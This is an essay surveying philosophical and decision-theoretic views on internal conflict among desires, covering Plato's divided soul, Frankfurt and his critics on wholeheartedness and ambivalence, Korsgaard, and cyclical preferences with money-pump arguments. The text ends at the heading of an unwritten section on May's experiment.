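# Internal Conflict Among Desires: Whether It Is a Function or a Defect of Decision-Making

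## What internal conflict is, and why it looks like a defect

A hungry and thirsty animal with food to its left and water to its right cannot go both ways at once. Experimenters have put mice in this position. An agent is in internal conflict when its desires, or the parts of it that make decisions, favour actions it cannot take together. An agent here is anything that chooses actions, whether an animal, a person or a machine. Ancient Greek philosophers argued about what such conflict reveals about the soul. Much later, biologists and mathematicians asked why a well-built decision-maker should have it at all.

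Philosophers dispute what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes likely to bring it about. A thirsty animal can desire water while standing still, because it would go to the water if nothing else held it back. Rival theories explain desire in terms of pleasure, the way a thing appears good, or the way attention keeps returning to reasons for having it. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder holds that to desire something is to use representations of it to drive reward-based learning. The action-based theory is the most useful for studying conflict because it doesn't require a desire to involve any particular feeling. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, describes a similar account, which defines a desire by its role, together with belief, in producing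 action.

People use the word "conflict" loosely for several things that can occur separately. Aims conflict when the agent cannot satisfy them all. Sometimes the conflict depends on the surroundings. An animal that cannot reach both food and water could have both if they were side by side, though it would still have to choose which to take first. Sometimes no rearrangement helps, as with a smoker who wants the next cigarette and also wants not to smoke it. Recommended actions can conflict even when the aims agree. Two guides who both want to bring their party to the same hut may point down different paths because one trusts the map and the other trusts the tracks in the snow. Different aims can also lead to the same action, as when an animal's food and water both lie to the left.

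In people, feeling torn is decent evidence of internal conflict, but it is not part of the definition. A person can choose between incompatible desires without distress, or agonise over two restaurants when almost nothing is at stake.

Ambivalence is narrower than internal conflict. It means wanting and not wanting the same thing, or wanting incompatible things, when neither desire gives way. A student torn between medicine and law no longer has a conflict if she stops wanting to study medicine on the day a law school accepts her. If she enrols in law and still wants to study medicine just as much, she is ambivalent.

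A unitary agent is one that a theorist models as pursuing one combined objective with one decision process. A subagent is a part of a decision-maker that influences the common action and that an observer can describe as having its own objective. A circuit that turns an animal towards water whenever the animal's blood gets too salty would qualify, even if the circuit doesn't think.

### Plato's argument for a divided soul

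The classic argument that internal conflict shows we have distinct parts comes from Plato's *Republic*, a dialogue of the fourth century BC with Socrates as its main speaker. In the fourth book, Socrates asks whether we learn, get angry, and crave food and drink with one thing in us or with three. He begins from the principle that the same thing never does or undergoes opposites in the same respect, in relation to the same thing, at the same time. A man who stands still while moving his hands seems to break this rule, but Socrates answers that part of him is at rest and part is in motion. A cleverer opponent might bring up a spinning top, which stays in place as a whole while it turns. Socrates replies that it is at rest with respect to its axis and moving with respect to its circumference. He adopts the principle as a hypothesis, without claiming to have proved it, and accepts that everything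 built on it falls if it turns out to be false.

He then counts striving for a thing and rejecting it as opposites. Next, he specifies that thirst, taken simply as thirst, is a desire for drink, not for hot, cold or good drink. The argument depends on this restriction because if thirst were a desire for good drink, a man who refused foul water might be doing so out of thirst itself, and a single desire would explain both the craving and the refusal.

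Socrates then points out that thirsty people sometimes refuse to drink. Such a man wants the drink and rejects it at the same moment. By the principle, then, one part of him urges him to drink and a different part forbids it, much as an archer pushes the bow away with one hand and draws with the other. The refusal comes from calculation, and Socrates attributes it to reason. He attributes the pull towards the drink to appetite. He introduces a third part, spirit, with the story of Leontius, who noticed some corpses at the place of execution and wanted to look at them. Disgusted, Leontius covered his head for a while, then ran up with wide eyes and told his eyes to take their fill.

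This proves surprisingly little about the hungry and thirsty animal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato's Ethics and Politics in The Republic*, the principle allows one soul to hold opposed attitudes in three ways. It can hold them at different times, even in rapid alternation, which is how Thomas Hobbes explained mental conflict. It can hold them towards different things, like a wish for champagne and a wish for a martini. Or it can hold them in different respects, and only in this third case does the argument require the soul to have parts. The animal is an example of the second case, since its hunger is for food and its thirst is for water.

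McAleer (2020), in *Plato's Republic*, makes the same point about someone who is very hungry and even more tired. He argues that the clash shows this person has many desires but doesn't show whether the soul is divided. Singpurwalla, in *The Tripartite Theory of Motivation in Plato's Republic*, also argues that Socrates was noticing more than people's inability to satisfy all their desires at once. She reads the thirsty man's case as a conflict between an impulse and a reasoned assessment of whether it is worth acting on. By this argument, much ordinary internal conflict is no evidence for subagents.

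Even the example of the man who refuses to drink leaves a gap in Plato's argument that the soul has parts. Nobody can both want to drink and not want to drink at the same time, because those states are contradictory. But this man wants to drink and also wants *not to drink*. He cannot satisfy both desires, but one undivided thing might still have both. Price (2008), in *Are Plato's Soul-Parts Psychological Subjects?*, raises this objection and finds a plausible answer in the work of Hendrik Lorenz, which is that Plato thinks of desire as a kind of motion in the soul. If a desire is a movement towards the drink and an aversion is a movement away from it, one thing cannot make both movements at once.

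That makes the argument work for anyone who thinks of desires as motions. The argument is harder to accept on the action-based theory, which treats a desire as a disposition, because a simple thing can have two dispositions that it cannot display together. A ball balanced on a ridge is disposed to roll left if nudged one way and right if nudged the other. Similarly, a man may be disposed to drink if his reasons against it vanished, and to refrain if his thirst did. Someone who thinks of desires this way can grant Socrates all his examples without accepting his conclusion.

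Even if the argument works, it shows where a division lies but does not by itself characterise the parts, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. It is also unclear whether there are exactly three parts, since appetite covers so many different cravings that it might need dividing again. Scholars also disagree about how much the parts are like agents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Soul* interprets the soul as including at least two distinct subjects, one that has the desire and another that has the aversion.

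Price resists the idea that Plato's parts are three minds sharing a body, because each part is aware of what goes on in the others, which would be odd if they were separate minds. He prefers to treat a part as something that contains desires without being the one who has them. McAleer adds the worry that if each part is a little person, it should have three parts of its own, and so on without end. That worry seems less serious, because a part can be simpler than the whole. If a part has a single aim and no inner opposition, there is no reason to divide it further.

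Something can have parts and still be one thing. Brown argues in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic* that Plato needs the soul to be a single whole as well as a plurality. Otherwise he could not explain why consciousness feels unified, or why we hold one person responsible whether reason or appetite moved him. Roelofs reaches a similar position in *You are both one self and many selves* by separating two senses of "self". In one sense, selves are personas that emerge from mental processes, and several of them may conflict. In the other, the self is the substrate underneath those processes, which remains one. The definition of a subagent requires only a part with a describable objective and some influence on what the whole agent does, so it does not depend on whether the self is one or many.

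Plato's just person still has all three parts of the soul, so he did not regard the division itself as a fault. He compares the soul to a city in which each class does its own work, and the fault arises when appetite tries to rule, which it is unfit to do. The idea that specialised parts can be good for the whole is therefore already in the *Republic*, though its ideal is parts in harmony, with reason in charge.

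### Preferences, limits and rewards

Modern work on the question uses terms from decision theory and computer science. Preferences are complete if, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They are transitive if, whenever the agent ranks A at least as high as B and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. An agent with incomplete preferences leaves some pairs of options unranked, which is different from ranking them as equally good.

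A utility function assigns higher numbers to outcomes an agent prefers more. Such a function exists if there are finitely many outcomes and the agent's preferences over them are complete and transitive. For an animal that would rather drink than eat, the function might assign 7 to drinking and 5 to eating. Assigning 70 and 50 would represent the same ranking, and neither assignment implies that the animal has these numbers in its brain.

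A decision procedure is boundedly optimal if no other procedure would do better overall under the same limits on computation, memory or information. A chess player with one minute per move may miss a win that she would have found with an hour to think. Her procedure is still boundedly optimal if no other way of using the minute would do better across the games she plays.

Reward and action value come from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn by trial and error. Reward is the number a learning agent receives after an action and tries to accumulate. The action value is the total future reward, usually discounted, that the learner expects from taking an action in a given situation:

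$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}[\,r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots\,]$$

Here $s$ is the situation, $a$ is the action, the $r$'s are the rewards that follow, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. If walking left brings food and a reward of 4 on the first step, walking right brings water and a reward of 6 on the third, and no other rewards follow, then with $\gamma=0.9$, left is worth 4 and right is worth $0.81\times 6=4.86$, so the learner goes right. These values already account for its hunger and thirst, so no conflict remains once it has compared them.

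### The evolutionary puzzle

That last calculation is what makes internal conflict look like a defect. Natural selection acts on how the whole animal fares, and a designer with a single purpose likewise cares about the overall result. An animal with one part straining towards the food and another towards the water may lose time and energy in the contest, or set off one way and turn back halfway. A unitary agent would compare two numbers and walk. Livnat and Pippenger (2006), in *An optimal brain can be composed of conflicting agents*, state the problem in these terms: internal conflict "appears maladaptive relative to a seamless decision-making process". (Their own answer, as the title suggests, is a mathematical proof that under natural physiological limits an optimal system can contain agents in conflict.)

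A body requires both water and energy, so it makes sense that it keeps track of both needs. It is harder to explain why the needs continue to conflict when a single process could have weighed them and settled on a choice.

Getting stuck is also a different problem from internal conflict. In an old story named after the medieval philosopher Jean Buridan, an ass stands exactly midway between hay and water and dies because it cannot choose. The ass lacks a rule for breaking ties, such as flipping a coin. An agent in its position would starve without such a rule and eat with one, whether it was perfectly unitary or made up of conflicting subagents.

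### Three claims in defence of conflict

Someone who says that internal conflict is "not a defect" may mean any of three things.

The weakest claim is that conflict is rationally permissible, meaning that an agent can have conflicting desires without violating any requirement of rationality. For example, a woman may want to attend both her brother's wedding and her daughter's graduation, which fall on the same day. On this view, if neither desire rests on a mistake, she has nothing to correct, though she has every reason to wish the dates were different. The evolutionary puzzle has little bearing on this claim about rationality, because selection can favour irrational habits of thought and a rational desire can lead an animal to lose its offspring.

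A further claim is that conflict is a by-product of an optimal design, meaning that it accompanies a good design without contributing to its success. For example, two departments in a hospital might each book the same operating theatre for their own patients. Their bookings sometimes clash, and nobody gains from it. But a central office that knew enough about every patient to prevent the clashes might cost more than the clashes do, in which case the best hospital the budget allows would still have them.

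The most ambitious claim is that conflict is useful in itself, so that the opposition produces some of the benefit. Opposing lawyers at a trial are a closer example of this than Plato's archer. Each lawyer wants a verdict that rules out the other's, and their contest may bring out evidence that a single investigator with a favourite theory would have overlooked. The archer needs both a push and a pull to bend the bow, but he can do both at once, so his hands are not in conflict in the sense defined here.

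We can tell the last two claims apart by imagining the conflict removed at no cost, with everything else unchanged. The hospital would run at least as well without its double bookings, but the court might well judge worse if both lawyers wanted the same verdict. So proving that the best available design contains conflict doesn't prove that the conflict helps, and neither proof would settle whether the woman with two invitations is being irrational.

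## Whether it is irrational to have conflicting desires

Someone who believes both that the last train leaves at 11:00 and that it leaves at 11:30 has made a mistake. She may not know which belief is wrong, but they can't both be true, so she has a reason to give up at least one. The woman whose brother marries on the day her daughter graduates also has two attitudes that don't fit together, because she wants to attend both ceremonies and will have to miss one. But missing something she wanted doesn't show that she was wrong to want it, and there is no fact she could check that would show one of her desires to be false.

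Philosophers who think conflicting desires are rationally permissible often start by contrasting desires with beliefs. A belief is correct only if it is true, and truths are always compatible with one another, so conflicting beliefs cannot all be correct. Whether this contrast is enough to defend conflicting desires depends on whether desires must meet a comparable standard.

### Regret for the option not taken

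Bernard Williams (1965), in *Ethical Consistency*, compared moral conflict with conflicts of belief and conflicts of desire. He observed that discovering a conflict between two of one's beliefs itself tends to weaken at least one of them, but discovering a conflict between two desires does not. A woman who learns that two events she wants to attend clash doesn't want to attend either any less.

Conflicting beliefs and conflicting desires also differ after she decides. If she concludes that the train leaves at eleven, she no longer believes that it leaves at half past. She may be sorry to lose the extra half hour, but she doesn't think of the old belief as a truth she had to give up. But if she decides to go to the graduation, she may still want to see her brother marry, and that desire can persist as regret about missing the wedding.

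Williams used this to argue that moral conflicts are more like conflicts of desire than conflicts of belief. In Greek legend, Agamemnon kills his daughter so that his fleet can sail. Williams thought a man might lie awake after such a choice even if he was quite sure that there was no better one. So regret need not mean that the person made a mistake.

A desire can persist after a person decides against it, but this doesn't prove that the desire is justified. Two lines in an optical illusion may still look unequal after someone has measured them and found them the same length, and the appearance is still wrong. To defend a desire that persists, we need some reason to think it was a response to something real.

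In *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution*, Feldman and Hazlett argue that goodness, unlike truth, can be inconsistent. No claim is both true and false, but a holiday in Norway can be good because it is pleasant and bad because it is expensive. They mean goodness in some respect, since going and not going cannot both be *best*. They also hold that it is fitting to desire something exactly when it is good. So if going would be good in one way and not going would be good in another, it is fitting to want to go and also to want not to go, and neither desire misrepresents anything.

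Some ordinary observations support their principle about fitting desire. We criticise a sadist for wanting what is bad. We are baffled by a man who wants a saucer of mud until he tells us what he sees in it. People start wanting krill oil because they come to think it is good for them.

Feldman and Hazlett go further and claim that when both options are good in some way, someone who wants only one of them is insensitive to the value of the other. This seems too strong. There are far more good things than anyone could want, and as Frankfurt (2005) points out in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, people reasonably take no interest in many things whose value they acknowledge. A woman who knows that raising children has its joys but doesn't want children isn't misjudging the value of raising them. The argument supports the claim that conflicting desires can be fitting, but not the claim that every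 reasonable person must have them.

Patricia Greenspan had earlier defended conflicting emotions on different grounds. As Feldman and Hazlett report her view, a judgement must take account of all of a person's evidence, while an emotion is appropriate if there are adequate reasons for it, whatever the reasons against it. Conflicting judgements can be replaced by one all-things-considered judgement, but there is no all-things-considered desire. Feldman and Hazlett object that this suggests an ambivalent person considers only half of her reasons at a time. Someone wondering whether to have a child may be aware of every consideration for and against and still feel drawn both ways. They instead explain the difference by what the attitudes are about, since goodness can be mixed in a way that truth cannot.

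### Wanting a thing and wanting its opposite

In 1980 the philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that a set of moral principles is consistent if there is some possible world in which people could obey all of them. She illustrated the idea with a card game. Two players split a shuffled deck and each turns over a card. Black cards beat red cards, and high cards beat low cards. When a red ace meets a black two, these rules give different winners. The rules are still consistent, because the cards could have fallen so that no such pair came up.

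Marcus's test distinguishes a flawed rule from a situation that makes a sound rule impossible to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* recounts a case in which a guard makes a mother named Sophie choose which of her two children will live, and tells her that both will die if she refuses. A single precept, to protect her children, gives her two obligations she cannot both meet. The precept passes the test because a mother could follow it in a world without the guard. If we extend the test from principles to desires, the desires of the woman with two invitations also pass, because the ceremonies could have fallen on different days.

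The test gives no such help to someone who wants to leave his job and also wants not to leave it. There is no possible world in which he both leaves and stays, so if consistency requires a world in which he gets everything he wants, he is inconsistent.

One response is to deny that a person who seems to have conflicting desires really has them. Frank Jackson gave this response about a man who would like wine with dinner but decides against it, knowing that he couldn't mark a set of logic exercises afterwards if he drank it. Jackson describes the man as having a single ranking, with an evening of marking first, an evening with wine second, and an evening with neither last. On this account, his desire for wine is just his preference for the second evening over the third. It doesn't compete with his preference for marking, so he isn't inconsistent.

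Jackson's treatment neatly describes someone who has already made up his mind. But as Feldman and Hazlett reply, we can easily imagine a man who hasn't ranked the marking against the wine, and Jackson doesn't show that this man's conflict is also unreal.

One could also say that the man with the job wants only some aspect of leaving and some aspect of staying. Perhaps he wants free evenings and the company of his colleagues, which could go together. This can be useful advice, because it may lead him to ask for shorter hours. But in some cases the aspects themselves conflict. He may want to stay because walking out would be disloyal, and also want to make a clean break.

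Marino (2009), in *On essentially conflicting desires*, argues that desires are inconsistent if a person could not fulfil all of them, whether or not they have the form "a and not-a". For example, a woman might want to be her father's only heir and also want her sister to inherit half. Neither desire is the bare negation of the other, yet no will could satisfy both. Marino calls such conflicts essential. She argues that they are quite common and no worse for a person than contingent conflicts, which arise only because of how things happen to be.

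It's hard to see why desires that could never be satisfied together would be worse than desires that merely happen to conflict. The woman with two invitations still misses one ceremony, and it helps her very little that they might have been a week apart. The practical difference is that some conflicts can't be prevented by planning. Marcus thought we should arrange our lives so that dilemmas arise less often, but no arrangement will let someone both leave a job and keep it. Someone who wants both can escape the conflict only if one of the desires changes, but that difficulty doesn't make the conflict irrational.

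If Marino is right, even an essential conflict between desires need not involve an error, but even a contingent conflict between beliefs does. Suppose you believe that the man at the bar is your dentist and that your dentist is in Madrid. These beliefs are logically compatible, but if the bar is in Leeds, at least one of them is false.

### Desires, judgements and intentions about one job

Suppose the man with the job is a teacher. Leaving would give him free evenings and a better salary, while staying would keep him with colleagues he likes and a class he has taught for three years. His desires to leave and to stay conflict, but both are fitting if each option would be good in the ways he thinks.

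Now suppose he concludes that, all things considered, leaving would be better than staying and staying would be better than leaving. These are judgements about how the options compare, and they cannot both be true. Like the woman with two beliefs about the train, he should give up at least one of them. In practice people are more likely to swing between such judgements than to hold both at once. The teacher may be certain on Sunday evening that he should go and certain on Friday afternoon that he should stay. If he has learned nothing in between, he is probably forgetting on one day something he knows on the other.

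Intentions can conflict as well. An intention commits a person to doing something, and he bases other plans on it. If the teacher intends to move to another city in July and also intends to teach the same class in September, he may sign a lease in the new city and volunteer for next year's school play. He could be right about what is good in each option and still be planning badly, because he knows he can't carry out both plans. A desire doesn't commit him in this way. He can want to stay while he packs up his classroom, without having to change his plan to move.

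For Feldman and Hazlett, the teacher is ambivalent only if he has both desires and judges neither option better. Ambivalence in this sense is narrower than having incompatible desires that both persist, since a person may judge one option better and still want both as strongly as before.

### Frankfurt's case for wholeheartedness

Harry Frankfurt developed the best-known argument that ambivalence is a defect, in essays such as *Identification and Wholeheartedness* and *The Faintest Passion*. In his later lectures, he describes our impulses and feelings as raw material that we must decide how to treat. We identify with some of our desires, which means accepting them as our own and giving them a place, however low, among our priorities. We disown others and give them no place at all. He imagines a loving father struck by a sudden impulse to kill his son. Frankfurt finds it preposterous to say,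 as some philosophers would, that this father has a weak reason to kill his son, which his love outweighs. He thinks a desire by itself gives a person a problem, and gives a reason only if the person accepts it.

Frankfurt doesn't object to conflicting desires as such. The father has them, and so does a recovering addict who craves a drug but firmly sides with his desire not to take it. Frankfurt would call both of them wholehearted, because each has disowned one of his conflicting desires. On Frankfurt's account, a person is ambivalent when he identifies with both sides, so there is no clear answer to what he really wants.

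His case against this condition runs roughly as follows:

1. A person's will is fully free when the desire that moves her to act is the one she wants to move her, and no higher-order desire of hers opposes it. (A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting to act from generosity.)
2. An ambivalent person wants each of two desires to move her, and they cannot both do so.
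3. So whichever desire she acts on, she acts against part of her own will.

Frankfurt also says that inner unity is a great good. In his view, when we step back to look at ourselves, we lose the easy spontaneity of animals and small children and risk becoming divided. Accepting our own motives restores that unity. He connects this with Spinoza's claim that the highest good we can hope for is a kind of acquiescence to oneself.

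In *The Reasons of Love* (2004), Frankfurt also compares a divided will to a contradictory belief. He says that believing a contradiction guarantees a failure of thought, because the person accepts and denies the same thing, and that a divided will prevents effective action, because the person moves in opposite directions at once. If that were right, the contrast between belief and desire would not hold for any desire a person identifies with.

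But the comparison doesn't hold for the teacher. He can resign, write a good letter of notice and train his replacement while still wanting to stay and regarding that wish as fully his own. Feldman and Hazlett note that an ambivalent person can still act, if necessary by flipping a coin. The person with the lease and the school play does move in opposite directions at once, but his trouble comes from conflicting intentions.

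The argument about freedom is better, though it proves less than Frankfurt wants. In his lectures he contrasts a person whose motives all agree with one who acts from an envy that he disapproves of but couldn't resist. The ambivalent teacher is neither. His motives conflict, but if he resigns, he acts from a desire that he accepts and that hasn't overpowered him, so it would be odd to say that he was forced to resign.

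It is also unclear how a person could become wholehearted in the way Frankfurt describes. If a conflict among ordinary desires needs a higher-order desire to settle it, a conflict among higher-order desires seems to need a still higher one, and so on. Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt introduced decisive commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction to stop this regress, but questions whether he succeeded.

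Frankfurt gives the example of someone checking a sum, who could go on checking forever. As lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare describe the case, at some point he decides that no further checking is warranted and commits to the answer. A person might likewise decide which of his desires to stand behind. The example shows how someone can reasonably stop deliberating. But a person who is confident of a sum has no reason to favour any other answer. By contrast, if the teacher decides to leave, his class is still as likeable as before, so his decision gives him no reason to stop wanting to stay.

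### Whether disowning a desire helps

In *Identification and Identity*, the philosopher David Velleman answers Frankfurt with the case of Freud's patient the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. Velleman objects that the patient had already tried something very like Frankfurt's cure. He treated his hatred as no part of himself, and on Freud's account this left him with obsessions and compulsions he couldn't understand. On the day the woman he loved was leaving, he moved a stone out of the road in case her carriage hit it. A few minutes later he felt compelled to put it back. Velleman suggests that he would have done better to accept both feelings as his own and let each temper the other.

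Frankfurt's lectures leave him open to this criticism, since he writes that we push unacceptable desires away and set up "barriers of repression and inhibition" against them. Davenport (2015), in *The Virtues of Ambivalence*, agrees that Frankfurt is unclear about how wholeheartedness differs from repression, but replies that the critics aren't attacking the best version of his view, which Davenport finds in Frankfurt's earlier work. That is a reasonable defence. One patient, seen through Freud's theories, is also slim evidence about people in general. The case does show that disowning a desire can go badly wrong, though it can also be the right thing to do, as it is for the father with the murderous impulse.

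Lippitt (2015), in *Forgiveness and the Rat Man*, applies Velleman's objection to a more ordinary case. He argues that one important kind of forgiveness, whether of others or of oneself, inherently involves ambivalence, which an ideal of wholeheartedness cannot easily accommodate. For example, a woman who forgives her brother for lying to her may still think the lie was serious and still feel some of her old resentment. If forgiveness required her to disown all of that resentment, many sincere acts of forgiveness wouldn't count.

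Feldman and Hazlett argue that wholeheartedness may not be worth having in cases like deciding whether to have a child. A woman can choose a side by dismissing her wish for a child as something her overbearing parents put into her head. But the wish may persist, leaving her in the same struggle with a part of herself that she now treats as foreign, which could well feel worse. If the wish goes away, she may have betrayed something she valued. Someone committed both to her independence and to continuing her family line would have to give up part of who she is to become wholehearted.

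The point about betrayal is weaker than it looks, because people outgrow commitments and can be authentic without keeping every value they once held. The objection is strongest against someone who drops a commitment in order to stop feeling divided, since the discomfort of a conflict isn't evidence about which side is mistaken.

Coates's *In Praise of Ambivalence* gives what is probably the most direct reply. Critics say that ambivalence deprives us of certain goods of agency. Coates answers that those goods all require normative competence, roughly the ability to recognise reasons and respond to them, and that this competence often leads people to be ambivalent. A teacher who sees how much his pupils rely on him and what the job is doing to his health is likely to feel the pull of both. If he felt only one, we might wonder what he had missed. As with Feldman and Hazlett's claim about insensitivity,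 this seems right about some reasons and wrong about others. A father who felt no pang at leaving his children for a new job abroad would be missing something, but a man who moved house without minding the loss of his old view would not.

In 2011, Marino extended her argument from desires in general to the ones a person endorses, which are the ones that worry Frankfurt. Endorsing two incompatible desires doesn't make them any harder to satisfy together. So if conflict between desires in general is not a defect, something else would have to be wrong with endorsing both.

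In a passage that Feldman and Hazlett quote, Frankfurt allows that in some circumstances it is only reasonable for a person to feel drawn in several directions, though he denies that ambivalence is ever desirable for its own sake. Feldman and Hazlett reply that he still makes the reasonable cases sound rare and painful, when they are commonplace and often fairly mild. In a separate draft, *In Defense of Ambivalence*, they also claim that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's wellbeing. That claim needs evidence about people's lives as well as an argument about reasons.

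According to *Emotional Self Dissonance*, a manuscript from January 2026, a person's projects, relationships and habits together form an orientation through which she experiences things emotionally, and tensions within that orientation are inevitable. Frankfurt could accept this, since he too calls such troubles part of the human condition. Something inevitable can still be a defect, as failing eyesight in old age is. *Taking Our Selves Too Seriously* argues more pointedly that the ideal of wholeheartedness makes conflict a defect of character in how it describes a healthy self. The paper proposes instead an ideal of humility, on which the self is multiple and precarious.

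### Korsgaard on acting as a whole

Christine Korsgaard has a different reason for thinking that agents need unity. She distinguishes what a person does from what merely happens in her. If a woman's arm jerks in her sleep, the movement is hers only in the sense that the arm is. An action has to come from the person as a whole. If her strongest impulse simply took over whenever she moved, the impulse would explain the movement, and it would be hard to say what *she* had contributed. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard concludes that agents must be unified, and that you have to "put your whole self, so to speak, behind your movements".

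Frankfurt thinks that a divided person lacks some freedom, but Korsgaard makes the more radical claim that a sufficiently divided person doesn't fully act at all. She argues that an action must belong to the whole person, that a movement belongs to the whole person only if that person is unified when making it, and that inner conflict of the relevant kind destroys this unity.

Whether conflicting desires prevent a person from acting depends on what it means to put your whole self behind a movement. If it meant having no desire against the movement, people would hardly ever act. A man who drives himself to the dentist, dreading it all the way, would not be acting, even though he made the appointment and is steering the car.

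Korsgaard's own model suggests a milder reading. Drawing on Plato's comparison of the soul with a city, she argues that a person has something like a constitution. Appetite proposes an action, reason decides whether to adopt it, and the decision belongs to the whole person because she reached it in the proper way. Korsgaard rejects the alternative picture, in which reason and passion fight and the winner gets its way. When a parliament passes a law by 51 votes to 49, the country has acted, although the 49 still disagree. Similarly, the teacher who thinks the matter over and resigns has acted as one person, even though he still wants to stay.

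On this reading, Korsgaard's argument doesn't count against his having conflicting desires, but it does count against him if he resigns in a temper on Tuesday, withdraws his resignation on Wednesday after a pleasant lesson, and resigns again on Thursday. He then has no working procedure, and it is fair to say that his moods are controlling his career. Even so, it would go too far to say that he hasn't acted, because his head teacher would rightly hold him responsible for all three letters.

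This also makes Korsgaard's position more compatible with the defence of inner plurality than it first appears. Roelofs recommends letting our several personas coexist democratically, and expects this to make our inner lives richer and more harmonious. Such a democracy would still need a constitution, but the personas wouldn't have to agree with one another.

### Deciding without a verdict

That leaves the person who has thought carefully and still can't say which option is better. He doesn't contradict himself, because he hasn't judged either option better. Feldman and Hazlett describe four situations in which this is reasonable, and the teacher could be in any of them. Leaving and staying may seem equally good to him, in which case it would be a mistake to call either one better. There may be no fact about how a higher salary compares with loyalty to a class. There may be a fact that he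 can't reasonably expect to work out, because too much depends on colleagues he hasn't met and a city he hasn't lived in. Or the new job may change what he cares about, so he has no stable values by which to compare the two lives.

In each situation he still has to do something, because if he puts off the decision for long enough he will have stayed. Feldman and Hazlett say that people in his position can choose and remain ambivalent afterwards, but they leave open how this is possible. Koi (2026) discusses a related difficulty in *Value-deflationist self-control*. On the standard conception, self-control means resolving a conflict of motives in favour of the option one ranks higher and then acting on it, which implies that someone without a ranking can't exercise self-control. Koi points out that people sometimes appear to exercise it while they are ambivalent, and defends a conception that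 allows for this. For example, the teacher might stop himself from sending an angry resignation at midnight because he hasn't yet decided whether to resign.

This is hard to reconcile with standard decision theory, which assumes complete preferences. If the teacher neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, he violates that assumption, and Feldman and Hazlett suggest that this is why Jackson never considers anyone like him. A decision theorist may take the violation as a sign that the teacher is irrational. But if he has overlooked nothing and believes nothing false, the violation may instead be a reason to doubt that rational people must be able to rank everything.

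## Combining conflicting desires into one ranking

Standard decision theory starts from a finished ranking and doesn't explain how someone with several desires arrives at one. A natural proposal is to treat each desire as a voter. Suppose a woman in a canteen can order pie, grilled fish or lentil soup, and cares about taste, health and price. By taste she ranks the pie first, then the fish, then the soup. By health she ranks the fish first, then the soup, then the pie. By price she ranks the soup first, then the pie, then the fish.

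Suppose a diner wants a meal that is tasty, cheap and healthy, and prefers one dish to another whenever it does better on at least two of these three counts. The pie beats the fish on taste and price, the fish beats the soup on taste and health, and the soup beats the pie on health and price. Her overall preferences run in a circle, so whichever dish she orders, another would better satisfy two of her three desires.

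The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that the Marquis de Condorcet described the same pattern among voters in 1785. Three people can each have a consistent ranking even though majority votes between pairs of options produce none. For the diner, this means that her choice of lunch may depend on which dishes she compares first. If she starts by comparing the pie with the fish and the fish with the soup, she prefers the pie to the fish and the fish to the soup, so she chooses the pie. If she starts by comparing the pie with the soup and the fish with the soup, she prefers the soup to the pie and the fish to the soup, so she chooses the fish.

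### How the cycle costs her money

A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her worse off by her own lights. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, sets out a standard version, which works on the diner like this:

1. She has ordered the pie. The waiter offers to change her order to soup, and she agrees because the soup is healthier and cheaper.
2. He offers to change the soup to fish. She agrees because the fish is tastier and healthier.
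3. He offers to change the fish back to pie for a fee of ten pence. She agrees because the pie is tastier and, even with the fee, cheaper.

She now has the dish she started with and owes ten pence more for it. The waiter can begin again.

This only works on someone who doesn't look ahead. If she knows all three offers are coming, she can reason backwards from the last. She would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave her with the pie and a fee to pay, and she would rather keep the soup. She therefore accepts the soup, refuses the fish and pays no fee.

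Gustafsson's answer is a different sequence, the Upfront Money Pump. The waiter first offers to confirm the pie for ten pence, which would end the offers. If she declines, he will offer the fish. If she declines that too, he will offer the soup, and if she declines all three she keeps the pie for free. At the last offer she would take the soup over the pie. At the second offer she would therefore be choosing between the fish and the soup, and would take the fish. So at the first offer she is choosing between the pie with the fee and the fish, and she pays the ten pence. She pays for a pie she could have kept for free, even though she knew the whole arrangement in advance and made no mistake in her reasoning.

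The order of the offers also matters because her first choice ends the sequence, so the argument needn't assume that she would keep trusting her own judgement after making an irrational choice.

### What the money-pump argument assumes

*Money-Pump Arguments* relies on more assumptions than the story suggests. It assumes that it is irrational to pay knowingly for what you could have kept for free, and that anyone who prefers one thing to another would give up at least some small amount to get it. It also assumes that a rational agent looks ahead, at least to situations she could reach without an irrational choice, and that her choice at each point should depend only on what she can still reach from there. Another assumption is that the sequence of offers is possible. The last is that if some preferences would force her to choose irrationally in even one possible situation, they are irrational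 in every situation, even if she never meets such a waiter.

The last assumption limits what we can conclude about function from the argument. Gustafsson says he isn't trying to show that cyclical preferences are likely to have bad effects. An animal that never trades might have them and still do well.

The assumption that only the remaining options matter can be challenged more directly. A diner could resolve at the door to refuse every offer. If she sticks to her plan, she keeps the pie for free, although at the last offer she must turn down soup she would prefer. The online essay *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* identifies this assumption as the critical one. In *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), Wlodek Rabinowicz accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but denies that rationality requires people to be resolute. He also questions whether being exploitable proves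 someone is irrational.

Resoluteness keeps her from losing money, but it doesn't help her choose lunch. If the waiter asks which of the three dishes she wants, then whichever she picks, she prefers one of the others. This seems a more serious problem than losing ten pence, and it doesn't depend on any assumptions about sequences of trades.

The money pump also may not show anything wrong with her desires. Each desire ranks the dishes without a circle, so the waiter couldn't exploit a diner who cared only about taste, or only about health. Brian Hedden has defended exploitable agents by comparing their successive selves to players in a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two people each choose sensibly but reach a result that both like less than another they could have reached together. Gustafsson replies that the players in this game have different preferences, whereas the person facing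 the trades has the same preferences throughout. This is a good reply if the players are successive selves, but it has less force if they are desires, which do favour different things. On that view, she loses the ten pence because her desires are combined by a bad voting rule.

### May's experiment

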